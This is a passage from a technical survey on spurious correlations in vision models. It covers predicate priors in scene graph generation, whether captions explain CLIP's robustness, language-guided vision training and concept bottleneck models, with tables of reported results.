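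They turned this into a baseline that detects the objects and then looks up how often each predicate occurred with that pair in training. An improved version also checks that the two objects' boxes overlap. When the models were given the correct objects, the improved baseline's recall@100 was 62.2%, compared with 67.1% for the team's full neural network. When the models had to find the objects themselves, the scores were nearly equal, at 30.1% for the improved baseline and 30.3% for the network.

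The look-up table does well because the test images have roughly the same joint label distribution as the training images. Suppose 70% of the labels for a person and a horse are "on" and 30% are "ride", in both training and test. A model that ignores the image and always answers "on" is right 70% of the time, so it scores higher than a model that judges from the image and is right 65% of the time for each predicate. If half the test labels were "ride", the first model would score 50% and the second would still score 65%.

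Mean recall partly corrects this. It calculates recall@k separately for each predicate and then takes the average:

mR@k = (R₁@k + R₂@k + … + Rₙ@k) / n,

where n is the number of predicates. In the example, always answering "on" gives a recall of 100% for "on" and 0% for "ride", so the mean recall is 50%, while the other model keeps its 65%. (The "mean" in the results of Zellers and colleagues is different, because it averages over tasks.) Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, point out that models with good ordinary recall could have a recall@100 of zero on predicates such as "parked on".

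Mean recall gives each predicate equal weight, but common combinations can still dominate the score for a predicate. If nearly every "ride" label in the test set involves a person and a horse, a model can score well on "ride" without ever recognising someone on an elephant. Measuring how a model handles rare combinations still requires scoring them separately.

Neither measure penalises false relationships between pairs that the annotators left unlabelled. In *Grounding Consistency*, Diomataris, Gkanatsios and colleagues found that leading models had close to 100% recall on "wear" while predicting that several people in a picture wore the same shirt. To test this, they fixed the box around a person and moved the shirt's box across the image. Zellers and colleagues' network predicted "wear" almost wherever the shirt's box was. A much simpler model that used only the boxes' positions was more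 precise, because it predicted "wear" only when the boxes overlapped.

Annotators left 87% of object pairs in VRD unlabelled, so Diomataris and colleagues used simple rules to identify wrong answers for those pairs. For example, if one person is wearing a shirt, nobody else in the picture can be wearing the same shirt. They then trained models to avoid relationships that did not fit the objects' positions. For one model, precision on predicates that require closeness, such as "wear" and "on", rose from 38.8% to 48.3%, while recall@50 stayed at about 57.6% and so did not reflect the improvement.

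### Removing the prior from a trained model

Tang and colleagues took the opposite approach to Baier and colleagues and tried to remove the influence of the prior. Their models predict a predicate from the visual features of the two objects, the objects' names and the surrounding region. If a dog is standing on a surfboard, the names and the surrounding region alone may bias the model towards "on", because "on" is much more common in the training data than "standing on".

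The method runs the trained model twice. The first run is normal. In the second, the objects' visual features are replaced by the average features of the training set, while their names and the surrounding region stay the same. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives

final score = score with the real objects − score with the average objects.

The remaining score comes from features of this particular dog and surfboard, such as the dog's straight legs. These scores are roughly log probabilities, so subtracting them amounts to dividing by the model's own prior for the pair. The method requires no retraining or outside knowledge.

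Tang and colleagues compared it with more common remedies, using one of their models on Visual Genome with the correct objects given:

| Per cent | Mean recall@100 | Recall@100, unseen triples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Giving rare predicates more weight | 21.9 | 0.9 |
| Showing rare predicates more often | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Subtracting the general bias | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Subtracting the bias for each pair | 29.1 | 18.2 |

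Giving rare predicates more weight improved mean recall but nearly eliminated correct predictions for unseen triples, which confirms that mean recall can be misleading about unseen combinations. Tang and colleagues argue that weighting destroys useful context, such as the knowledge that people read books rather than eat them. However, showing rare predicates more often, which aims at the same balance, left recall on unseen triples almost unchanged. The collapse may therefore come from the effect of very large weights on training rather than from balancing itself.

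Subtracting only the dataset's general bias worked almost as well here as subtracting the bias for each pair. The difference was larger when the model also had to name the objects, with 2.0% on unseen triples for the general correction and 4.5% for the pair-specific one. The benefit of the pair-specific correction also depended on the model's design, ranging from 0.4 to 3.7 points of recall on unseen triples across six versions when the objects were given.

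Both adding a prior and removing one can help with unseen combinations, depending on how much of the same information the model already uses. The predicate classifier that Baier and colleagues started from did not receive the objects' names, so it had little information about which relationships were plausible. The models of Tang and colleagues received the names but relied on them too heavily.

The correction lowered ordinary recall. Tang and colleagues examined the predictions newly scored as wrong and found that the model had mostly replaced common predicates with more specific ones, such as "standing on" for "on". Many of these predictions may be accurate, even though the annotators used a more general predicate.

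Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, addressed the related problem that models tend to exaggerate the skew in their training data. In one dataset of activities, men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but a trained model predicted a man in only 16% of cooking images. Their method requires the predicted ratio of men to women for each activity, across the whole test set, to stay within a set margin of the training ratio. The algorithm makes predictions, finds the activities that violate this limit, adjusts the scores for men and women in those activities, and repeats. The adjustments mainly change predictions for images where the model was nearly undecided.

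In the cooking example, the predicted share of men rose from 16% to 20%. The method reduced the average exaggeration by more than 40% on each of two tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it uses the training ratios as its target, so it limits how far a model exaggerates the skew without removing the skew. If men were the cooks in half of the test images, keeping the predicted share of men near 33% would still be wrong. A developer who knew the true ratio could use that as the target instead, although a correct total does not guarantee that each image is labeled correctly.

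### Knowledge graphs and image-text models

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as "a fork is used for eating". It looks promising for unseen combinations because its facts do not come from the training images. Gu, Zhao and colleagues used ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts, in *Scene Graph Generation with External Knowledge and Image Reconstruction*. For each object it detected, their model retrieved the eight most common facts, turned them into numbers and used the most relevant ones to refine the object's features.

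On VRD, with the model finding the objects itself, adding knowledge from ConceptNet raised recall@100 from 22.3% to 24.6%. Gu and colleagues also reached 24.6% without outside knowledge, by training the model to reconstruct the image from the objects it had detected. Using both gave 25.0%. ConceptNet may have supplied useful facts, but an overall gain of this size is possible without them. Gu and colleagues did not report unseen triples separately, so the gain could also come entirely from combinations seen in training.

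Chen, Rezayi and Li, in *More Knowledge, Less Bias*, extended an existing set of 104 ConceptNet facts with facts from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database. They kept 51 of the 305 facts found by an automatic search, removing confusing or irrelevant ones, such as the use of boots for torture. Adding the Wikidata facts raised mean recall@50 from 18.1% to 18.6%. When the model also had training statistics and word vectors, the gain was smaller, from 19.3% to 19.5%.

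Their complete system reached 36.7%, but it also trained on fewer examples of the common predicates and adjusted its predictions using a record of which predicates the model often confused. Adjusting the predictions with the knowledge graph's links between predicates, but without that record, gave worse results than no adjustment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs raise mean recall but lower ordinary recall, and they don't report separate results for unseen triples either.

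Zareian, Wang and colleagues tried to learn common sense from the scene graphs themselves in *Learning Visual Commonsense for Robust Scene Graph Generation*. They hid 30% of the objects and predicates in training graphs and trained a network to fill them in without the image. The network recovered 60.7% of the hidden predicates, compared with 44.4% for a frequency table. It also frequently predicted book–under–bed, a plausible triple that never occurs in the training data.

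Adding the network of Zareian and colleagues to existing image models helped less when those models already used training statistics. Mean recall@100 rose from 10.5% to 12.9% for a model without such statistics, from 14.4% to 15.3% for the network of Zellers and colleagues, and from 19.2% to 19.3% for a model with the statistics built in more deeply. The added network can also change a correct prediction because it is unusual. In one example, it changed an elephant drawing a picture into a person drawing a picture. Zareian and colleagues therefore weighted the image model's predictions and the network's by their confidence, so that a clear view of the elephant could override the prior.

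Recent work gets its knowledge from large models trained on images and text. *SGFormer++* (2026) reports results on unseen triples in three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes:

| Per cent, unseen triples | Recall@50 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGFN, vision only | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| VL-SAT, with knowledge from CLIP | 15.7 | 30.5 |
| SGFormer++, with knowledge from a vision-language model | 23.3 | 36.6 |

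The gains on unseen combinations are larger than those from Wikipedia or ConceptNet. But the three systems differ in more than their source of knowledge, so the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from language. Measuring that would require training the same system with and without the added knowledge.

Some newer methods need no relationship labels. *ZING-3D* (2025) describes a shift towards scene graphs built by vision-language models without further training. These graphs can include objects and predicates that no labelled dataset covers, which makes it harder to define an unseen combination. A triple may be absent from VRD or from a set of indoor scans but appear many times in the captioned web images used to pretrain the model. High recall on such a triple may then reflect wider pretraining coverage rather than an ability to combine familiar parts in a new way.

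## Training with and without language on the same images

Models trained on captions have usually learned from different images than models trained on labels, and often from far more. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million captioned web images, while ImageNet's standard training set has 1.2 million. When CLIP handles new data better, the reason could be the captions or the images. To separate the two, researchers train two models on the same images, one with language and one without.

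### Effective robustness

A fair comparison has to allow for general accuracy, because models that do better on ImageNet's own test images tend to do better on other test sets too. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness in 2020. It is the accuracy a model achieves on a changed test set beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

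effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the changed test set, and β is a curve fitted to many models trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Suppose that ImageNet models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on a changed test set. A CLIP model that also has 75% on ImageNet but scores 69% on the changed set then has an effective robustness of 6 points. These figures are close to the real ones for ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on it, and OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

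Other changed test sets contain sketches of the ImageNet classes (ImageNet-Sketch) or paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from random angles, comes closest to testing unusual label combinations. But none of these results is broken down by group, so a model can have high effective robustness and still fail on a rare combination.

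### Captions and labels for the same photographs

Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and an early release listed each image's web address, so they could look up the photographers' original titles, descriptions and tags. They found this text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images and called the collection ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of these images, the text includes the class name. The rest of the text varies a lot. A photograph of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck" and has tags including "lake" and "water", while the text for a rocking chair is a joke about someone's mother having left the building.

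They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and labels. With all the images, the classifier was much more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% against 31.5%. To compare effective robustness, Fang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on smaller random portions of the data. Two of the smaller classifiers had about the same ImageNet accuracy as the full CLIP model:

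| Accuracy, per cent | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

If captions had no effect on robustness, the caption-trained model's scores (middle row) should fall between those in the other two rows. They do on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, but the model is slightly worse than expected on sketches and about 2 points better on ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model follow roughly the same line, and that neither comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

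The ObjectNet result may be an exception, since the caption-trained models lead by about 2 points at other training sizes too. A CLIP model trained on captions that only named the object, such as "a photo of a drake", had no such lead. It scored 13.9% on ObjectNet, compared with 15.8% for a classifier that was slightly less accurate on ImageNet. Details in real captions may therefore help a little with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. This evidence is weak because the difference is small and the caption-trained models and the classifiers used different training settings.

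The text encoder might have learned too little from half a million captions, so Fang and colleagues also tried starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they kept that encoder fixed during training, but it did not improve effective robustness.

Their other experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP models do show effective robustness. They started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar numbers to two altered copies of the same picture and different numbers to different pictures. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. If a caption contained exactly one, they used it as the image's label and discarded the rest of the text. This labeled 1.7 million images, or 11.4% of the set, which they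 used to train the network as an ordinary classifier.

| Accuracy, per cent | ImageNet | Average on changed test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then matched labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The simpler method nearly matched CLIP on both measures, and its effective robustness was similar. The method still depended on language because its labels came from captions. But the model never learned from anything else in the text, such as descriptions of the setting, and no language model was involved.

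Fang and colleagues also found that neither the wording of the text prompts nor training on ImageNet images with CLIP-like objectives explained CLIP's robustness. They conclude that this robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of CLIP's training images. In their view, language helps indirectly, because captions allow training on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

### How much the choice of images explains

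The advantage of varied images also depends on which test set is used as the baseline. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution accuracy only for models trained on ImageNet. A model trained on YFCC may do worse on ImageNet than on images like its own, so its accuracy on other test sets looks surprisingly high compared with its ImageNet accuracy. When Shi and colleagues used YFCC test images as the baseline instead, the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

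Their solution is to predict accuracy on the changed test set from both in-distribution accuracies. Writing L(a) for ln(a/(1 − a)), which turns the curves into nearly straight lines, the prediction is

L(predicted accuracy) = w₁ · L(accuracy on ImageNet) + w₂ · L(accuracy on YFCC) + b,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting many models. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. For CLIP models trained on YFCC, average effective robustness fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. For those trained on a 15-million-image part of LAION, with LAION accuracy in place of YFCC accuracy, it fell from 5.96 points to zero.

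At a given ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models are still better at recognising sketches and paintings. But they are only about as good at this as their accuracy on web images would predict, so they show no extra ability to handle unfamiliar images. Shi and colleagues note that sketches and paintings may also be less unfamiliar to a model trained on a large web collection. The result fits the finding of Kempf and colleagues that CLIP recognises sketches better when its training images include more styles, but it does not support the idea that language made the difference.

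A more recent comparison avoids most of this problem by using the same images for both models and reaching almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and the image-only method DINO on 10 million images from DataComp, with the same network design and the same number of passes through the data. They then trained a simple classifier on the features of each:

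| Accuracy, per cent | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Accuracy dropped by about 13 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 for both CLIP and DINO, so captions made no difference to robustness here, though they did help CLIP tell cars and birds apart. When Liu and colleagues looked at pairs of images on which the models disagreed, CLIP tended to group pictures by the type of object or by text visible in them, while DINO grouped them more by colour and style.

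The bird result is relevant to shortcuts because the birds in Waterbirds also come from the CUB collection. Captions that make bird species easier to recognise could reduce a network's reliance on the background. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and captions that mention lakes could also strengthen the background feature.

### How detailed captions could weaken a shortcut

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that varied images are only part of the explanation. They prove that training on captions can reduce reliance on spurious features in a simplified model with linear image and text encoders, where each image is a few numerical features plus noise. They describe two ways this happens.

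Training with captions can make a model distinguish between images of the same class. Suppose most training photographs of cows show them on grass, and the grass looks much the same while the cows differ in colour, shape and posture. A classifier trained on labels can get most of these images right by detecting grass, without learning to tell one cow from another. CLIP is also trained to match each picture with its own caption rather than the captions of other cow pictures. If the captions say "brown cow lying down" and "spotted calf facing left", detecting grass doesn't help, so the model has to learn what cows look like.

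To put numbers on this, let the animal feature average +1 for cows and −1 for another class, and let the background feature be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the simplified model, the score in favour of "cow" is proportional to

(1 + v) · animal + (2p − 1) · background,

where p is the share of training images with the usual background and v is the variance of the animal feature, provided that the captions describe this variation. If they never do, v drops out. Take p = 95% and v = 1, and consider an unusual-looking cow on sand, with an animal feature of 0.6:

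| | Weight on the animal | Weight on the background | Score for "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions describe each cow | 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 |
| Captions only say "cow" and "grass" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 |

A positive score means "cow", so only the model with detailed captions gets this picture right. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference, because it does not change how often grass and cows appear together.

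Xue and colleagues apply a theorem by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues to the label-trained classifier. Under the theorem's assumptions, a very large linear model gets at most a third of the minority examples right. Under the same assumptions and with v = 1, the caption-trained model gets about 69% of them right. If each background is equally common at test time, the caption-trained model's accuracy is at least 81%, compared with at most 67% for the classifier. If the test data has the same proportions as the training data, the classifier is more accurate, at about 99% compared with 93%.

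The other mechanism is that captions mention details about one class in images of another. Suppose every training image labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some images of wolves have bare trees in the background. A classifier trained on labels learns little about trees from the wolf images, because their label is only "wolf". A model trained on captions can learn from a caption such as "a wolf among bare trees" that trees need not be green.

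How well this works depends on how often captions include such details. Consider an example with 200 classes, where the shortcut is twice as strong as the true feature and features are half as strong when they appear in images of other classes. If the captions contain only the class name, a bare tree gets 1 point towards "tree" for its shape and loses 4 for not being green. If the captions mention everything in the picture, it gets about 26 points for its shape and still loses 4 for not being green. Xue and colleagues prove that accuracy goes from at most 50% to 100% once the captions mention more than a certain share of the side details, which is 44% in this example according to their formula.

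Real captions may fall well short of this because of reporting bias, since someone posting a picture of a wolf has little reason to describe the trees. Stronger shortcuts also require many more classes. If the shortcut is ten times as strong as the true feature and side features are a third as strong as usual, even complete captions are not enough until there are about 3,600 classes.

### Whether the theory conflicts with the experiments

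Xue and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour for their class. They used lists of numbers as captions so that they could control how much detail each one gave. Caption-trained models handled new combinations of digit and colour better than a label-trained classifier, but only if the captions distinguished individual digits within a class, such as 3 from 4 in the class "0 to 4". Detail about the shade of the background had little effect. This is good evidence for the comparison within classes, although the captions contained no real language.

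Their tests on photographs are less direct. On two captioned datasets, training with captions gave higher effective robustness than training with labels. But in the main comparison, they trained only small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders. Both models started with features learned from 400 million captions, so the test shows how best to use those features, not whether captions were needed to learn them. Replacing the captions with class names lowered robustness in the same setting.

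In another test, Xue and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch and removed the comparisons between images and captions of the same class. Robustness fell, as the theory predicts. The test shows that these comparisons contribute to CLIP's robustness, but it does not compare CLIP with training on labels.

The two papers' broad conclusions conflict. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its training images, while Xue and colleagues call the training method and detailed captions crucial. But the theorem and the ImageNet-Captions result can both be right, because the theorem applies only when captions describe the features that matter, and a joke about someone's mother doesn't describe how rocking chairs vary. Both groups agree that captions consisting only of class names don't improve robustness.

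The result of Liu and colleagues is less relevant to the theory because they used labels to train a classifier on top of both models. Xue and colleagues predict an advantage only for zero-shot classification, since a classifier trained on labels can pick up the shortcut again even from good features. Fang and colleagues used zero-shot classification for their caption-trained models, so their experiment is the better test of ordinary captions, and they found almost no gain. The research still lacks a comparison that trains networks from scratch on the same photographs with increasingly detailed captions and reports results separately for each combination of object and background.

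### Class descriptions and frozen language blocks

Training can also use language without captions for individual images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of adding a language model to an ordinary classifier trained on labels.

In the explicit method, someone writes a description of each class, and a language model that stays fixed turns it into a list of numbers. Training then minimises

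classification error + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²,

where N is the number of images in a batch. S_v is an N × N table of how similar the network's features are for each pair of images, and S_l is the same table for the descriptions of their classes. The double bars mean that one squares the differences between the tables and adds them up. The constant λ sets how much this second term counts. If the descriptions of "cat" and "dog" are more alike than those of "cat" and "truck", the image features should follow the same pattern. The language model is no longer needed once training ends.

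The implicit method uses no descriptions. It places a fixed block from a language model between the image network and the final classifier:

prediction = h(p₂(B(p₁(g(x))))).

Here g is the image network, B is the language block, h is the classifier, and p₁ and p₂ are trainable layers that convert between the different list lengths. *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023) introduced a similar design earlier, and stresses that the layer before the block need not translate images into anything like language.

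Gowda and colleagues tested both methods on Waterbirds and on a skewed version of CelebA. In this version, the target label is gender and the spurious attribute is hair colour, the reverse of the usual benchmark. Most training images show either a blond woman or a man with another hair colour.

| Accuracy, per cent | Ordinary training | Class descriptions | Language block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 94.7 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
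| Blond women | 92.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Blond men | 56.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Non-blond women | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Landbirds on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

For non-blond women, accuracy rose by 20.0 points with class descriptions and 26.1 points with the language block. For waterbirds on land, the gains were 5.6 and 7.6 points. Gowda and colleagues report some of these gains as relative increases, such as 94% for non-blond women, which sound larger because the starting accuracy was low.

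Accuracy on the worst groups remained poor. Even the best method misclassified almost half of the non-blond women and four out of five waterbirds on land. The baseline was also unusually weak, since ordinary training reached 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

On Waterbirds, much of the gain was a general improvement in accuracy. Accuracy for waterbirds was 64 points higher on water than on land with ordinary training, 65 points higher with class descriptions and 67 points higher with the language block. The background mattered as much as before for waterbirds, although the corresponding gap for landbirds shrank by 4 or 5 points. On CelebA, the accuracy gap between blond and non-blond women fell from 64 points with ordinary training to 48 with class descriptions and 43 with the language block, which is better evidence that the methods weakened a shortcut.

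The explicit method also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6%, and the same models improved from 10.6% to 15.0% on ImageNet-R. Without a curve fitted to other models' accuracies on both datasets, one can't tell whether the ImageNet-R gain is larger than expected from the TinyImageNet gain.

### Meaning or useful numbers

Gowda and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether the meaning of the language was responsible. These are the overall accuracies on the skewed CelebA, averaged over three runs:

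| | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3 |
| Class descriptions | 72.1 |
| Class names only | 70.0 |
| Shuffled descriptions | 68.9 |
| Descriptions, language model with random weights | 67.3 |
| Language block | 75.9 |
| Block with its pretrained weights shuffled | 70.9 |
| Block with random weights | 57.4 |
| Added layers p₁ and p₂, no block | 62.3 |

With class descriptions, more than half of the gain remained when the language model had random weights and so could not represent what the descriptions meant. The formula suggests that this is because language determines only one of the two values in the table S_l. The task has two classes, so each entry is either 1, for two images of the same class, or the similarity between the two descriptions, for two images of different classes. The entries of 1 train the network to give all women similar features, whatever their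 hair colour, and the labels alone would be enough for that.

For the same reason, swapping the two descriptions would not change the table. If the researchers shuffled them this way, the difference between 72.1% and 68.9% must come from something other than the descriptions' meaning, such as chance variation between runs.

The descriptions' meaning probably matters more when there are more classes, since the table then contains many different similarities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, correct descriptions raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.1%, while shuffled ones lowered it to 93.1%. Another dataset contains common objects in six picture styles, which the network learned one after another. Accuracy there was 24.2% without descriptions, 24.8% with shuffled ones and 27.7% with correct ones. These results are better evidence that Gowda and colleagues' descriptions contributed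 real knowledge, but neither dataset tests a known shortcut.

The random-weights control rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the language block's gain, that any fixed block of this design would help. Its results varied widely between runs, with a spread of 8.1 points, but their average was below that of ordinary training. The shuffled-weights control is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on meaning. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each part of the block should destroy most of what the language model had learned while keeping the same mix of large and small values, yet about two thirds of the gain remained. The other 5 points may depend on knowledge of language or on some other property of how the weights were arranged.

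Each image enters the block as a single item, so attention, the mechanism language models use to compare the words in a sentence, has nothing to compare and cannot choose between image regions. This also counts against one explanation that Gowda and colleagues offer, that the block picks out the meaningful parts of the picture. The image network in front of the block may still learn different features, because training errors pass back to it through the block. Using the text encoder from CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text, gave only 70.5%.

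Gowda and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. They trained the block variant with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and the other models with SGD. They say the block needs AdamW to train stably. Ordinary training scored 61.3% with SGD and 58.0% with AdamW, so the optimiser alone does not explain the block's advantage. It does affect the comparison between methods, because class descriptions reached 62.8% with AdamW and their gain over ordinary training shrank from about 11 points to 5.

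Other evidence also suggests that language pretraining can give a vision model a good starting point for reasons unrelated to meaning. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, took language models, replaced the first layer with one that accepts images, and trained them as image classifiers. They compared pretrained weights with random starting weights in the same network:

| Test accuracy, per cent | Random start | Language-pretrained start |
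|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-2, CIFAR-100 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2, ImageNet | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B, CIFAR-10 | 79.7 | 89.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B, CIFAR-100 | 49.3 | 64.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B, ImageNet | 64.0 | 67.7 |

Pretraining on text helped in every case, by between 1 and 15 points. It also helped when Luo and Shen gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, which a network can fit only by memorising. GPT-2 fitted 93.9% of these labels when it started from pretrained weights and 34.2% when it started from random weights. Knowing what words mean cannot help with random labels, so the pretrained weights must have made training easier in some other way. This could be a disadvantage on skewed data, where a network that easily memorises the few exceptions has less need to learn the true feature.

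Luo and Shen also compared GPT-2 with Chronos-T5, a model pretrained on time series, which are sequences of measurements without words. With correct labels, Chronos-T5 had higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.2% against 87.1%) and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (79.7% against 76.2%), while GPT-2 did better on CIFAR-100 (60.4% against 58.1%). These results show that a model can get a comparable start from data without word meanings, but they don't isolate the effect of language, because the two models differ in design as well as in pretraining.

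Luo and Shen found that language models have many more unusually large weights than models trained on images. Shuffling the weights, as Gowda and colleagues did, would preserve these large weights, which could explain why the shuffled block still worked. Neither study tested this explanation. Luo and Shen did not use data with a known spurious attribute, and Gowda and colleagues did not try a block pretrained on something other than language. Repeating the CelebA experiment with a time-series block of the same design would show how much of the gain for non-blond women depends on language.

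## Telling a model what to look for

Class descriptions and language blocks change a model's features without specifying what in the image counts as evidence. People often know this. A birdwatcher can list the traits that separate one species from another, and anyone can say that the label depends on the bird, not the scenery. Researchers have built such knowledge into models by making them predict named traits before the label, or by penalising them for using the wrong part of the image.

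### Predicting named features before the label

A concept bottleneck model estimates a set of named features, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

c = g(x), y = f(c),

where x is the image, c the list of concepts and y the label. In their bird model, g is a network that estimates 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black, and f is a linear classifier that chooses one of the 200 species in the CUB collection. The background can affect the answer only by changing one of the 112 estimates.

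One can train the two parts in several ways. The independent version trains f on the true concepts, and the sequential version trains it on the estimates from g. The joint version trains both parts together to minimise

species error + λ · (sum of the errors on all concepts),

where λ sets how closely the bottleneck has to match the named concepts.

To test whether this reduces reliance on the background, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Robins might always appear against the sky in training and on grass in the test. Unlike Waterbirds, TravelingBirds has no exceptions to the pairing in its training set.

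| Species error, per cent | Ordinary CUB photographs | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck cut the error on shuffled backgrounds by 13 to 15 points but raised it on ordinary photographs by 2 to 7 points. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to concepts being shared across species. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds, and the background predicts wing colour much less well than it predicts species.

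This explanation implies that the benefit depends on how often each concept appears with each background. In Waterbirds, a concept found only in waterbirds, such as webbed feet, would appear on water 95% of the time, just as the waterbird label does. A detector for webbed feet could then use the same shortcut. Koh and colleagues caution that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

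Their TravelingBirds comparison also leaves out a useful control, a network trained to predict the concepts alongside the species without having to base the species prediction on them. This network had the lowest error of all on ordinary photographs, at 16.2%. Without its TravelingBirds result, we can't tell whether the gain there came from the extra concept labels or from the bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues set the concept labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that all images of a species therefore share the same concept labels. This is a weakness because the network has to predict "black wing" even when a crow's wing is hidden, and may learn to do so from something else in the picture.

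A list of concepts can even contain the shortcut. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested bottlenecks on Waterbirds with concepts for both birds and backgrounds, and the models relied on the background concepts. Retraining a linear bottleneck with only the bird concepts raised accuracy on the worst groups by 13.3 and 13.1 points. Deleting the background concepts without retraining did not work. For a second type of bottleneck, it raised accuracy for landbirds on water by 39.7 points but lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water by 53.2 points. Someone therefore has to identify the spurious concepts before training the final classifier.

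### KnoBo: concepts from medical texts

Koh and colleagues needed people to choose and label the concepts. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) automated both steps for chest X-rays and skin lesions. Their method, KnoBo (knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks), has three parts.

It begins by building a list of concepts. A search program looks up each disease name in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and passes the ten best matches to the language model GPT-4, which turns them into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The instructions forbid questions that contain the disease's name or can't be answered from the image. Each new question then becomes a search query, until the list has about 200 entries. Yang and colleagues keep the 150 whose detectors are most accurate.

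Yang and colleagues then train a detector for each concept, using images separate from the final task. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital images with radiologists' reports. For each concept, a smaller language model labels 2,000 reports by whether they imply that the concept is present. Yang and colleagues use these labels to train a simple classifier on top of a fixed CLIP image encoder, which they had already trained on medical images and text. No comparable reports exist for skin lesions, so they used a version of GPT-4 that accepts images to generate descriptions of 56,590 lesion images.

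The last part is a linear classifier that predicts the disease from the 150 concept probabilities. For each pair of disease and concept, a language model states whether the concept should count for the disease (s = +1) or against it (s = −1). Training adds the following penalty to the usual classification error:

penalty = average over all pairs of |tanh(w) − s|,

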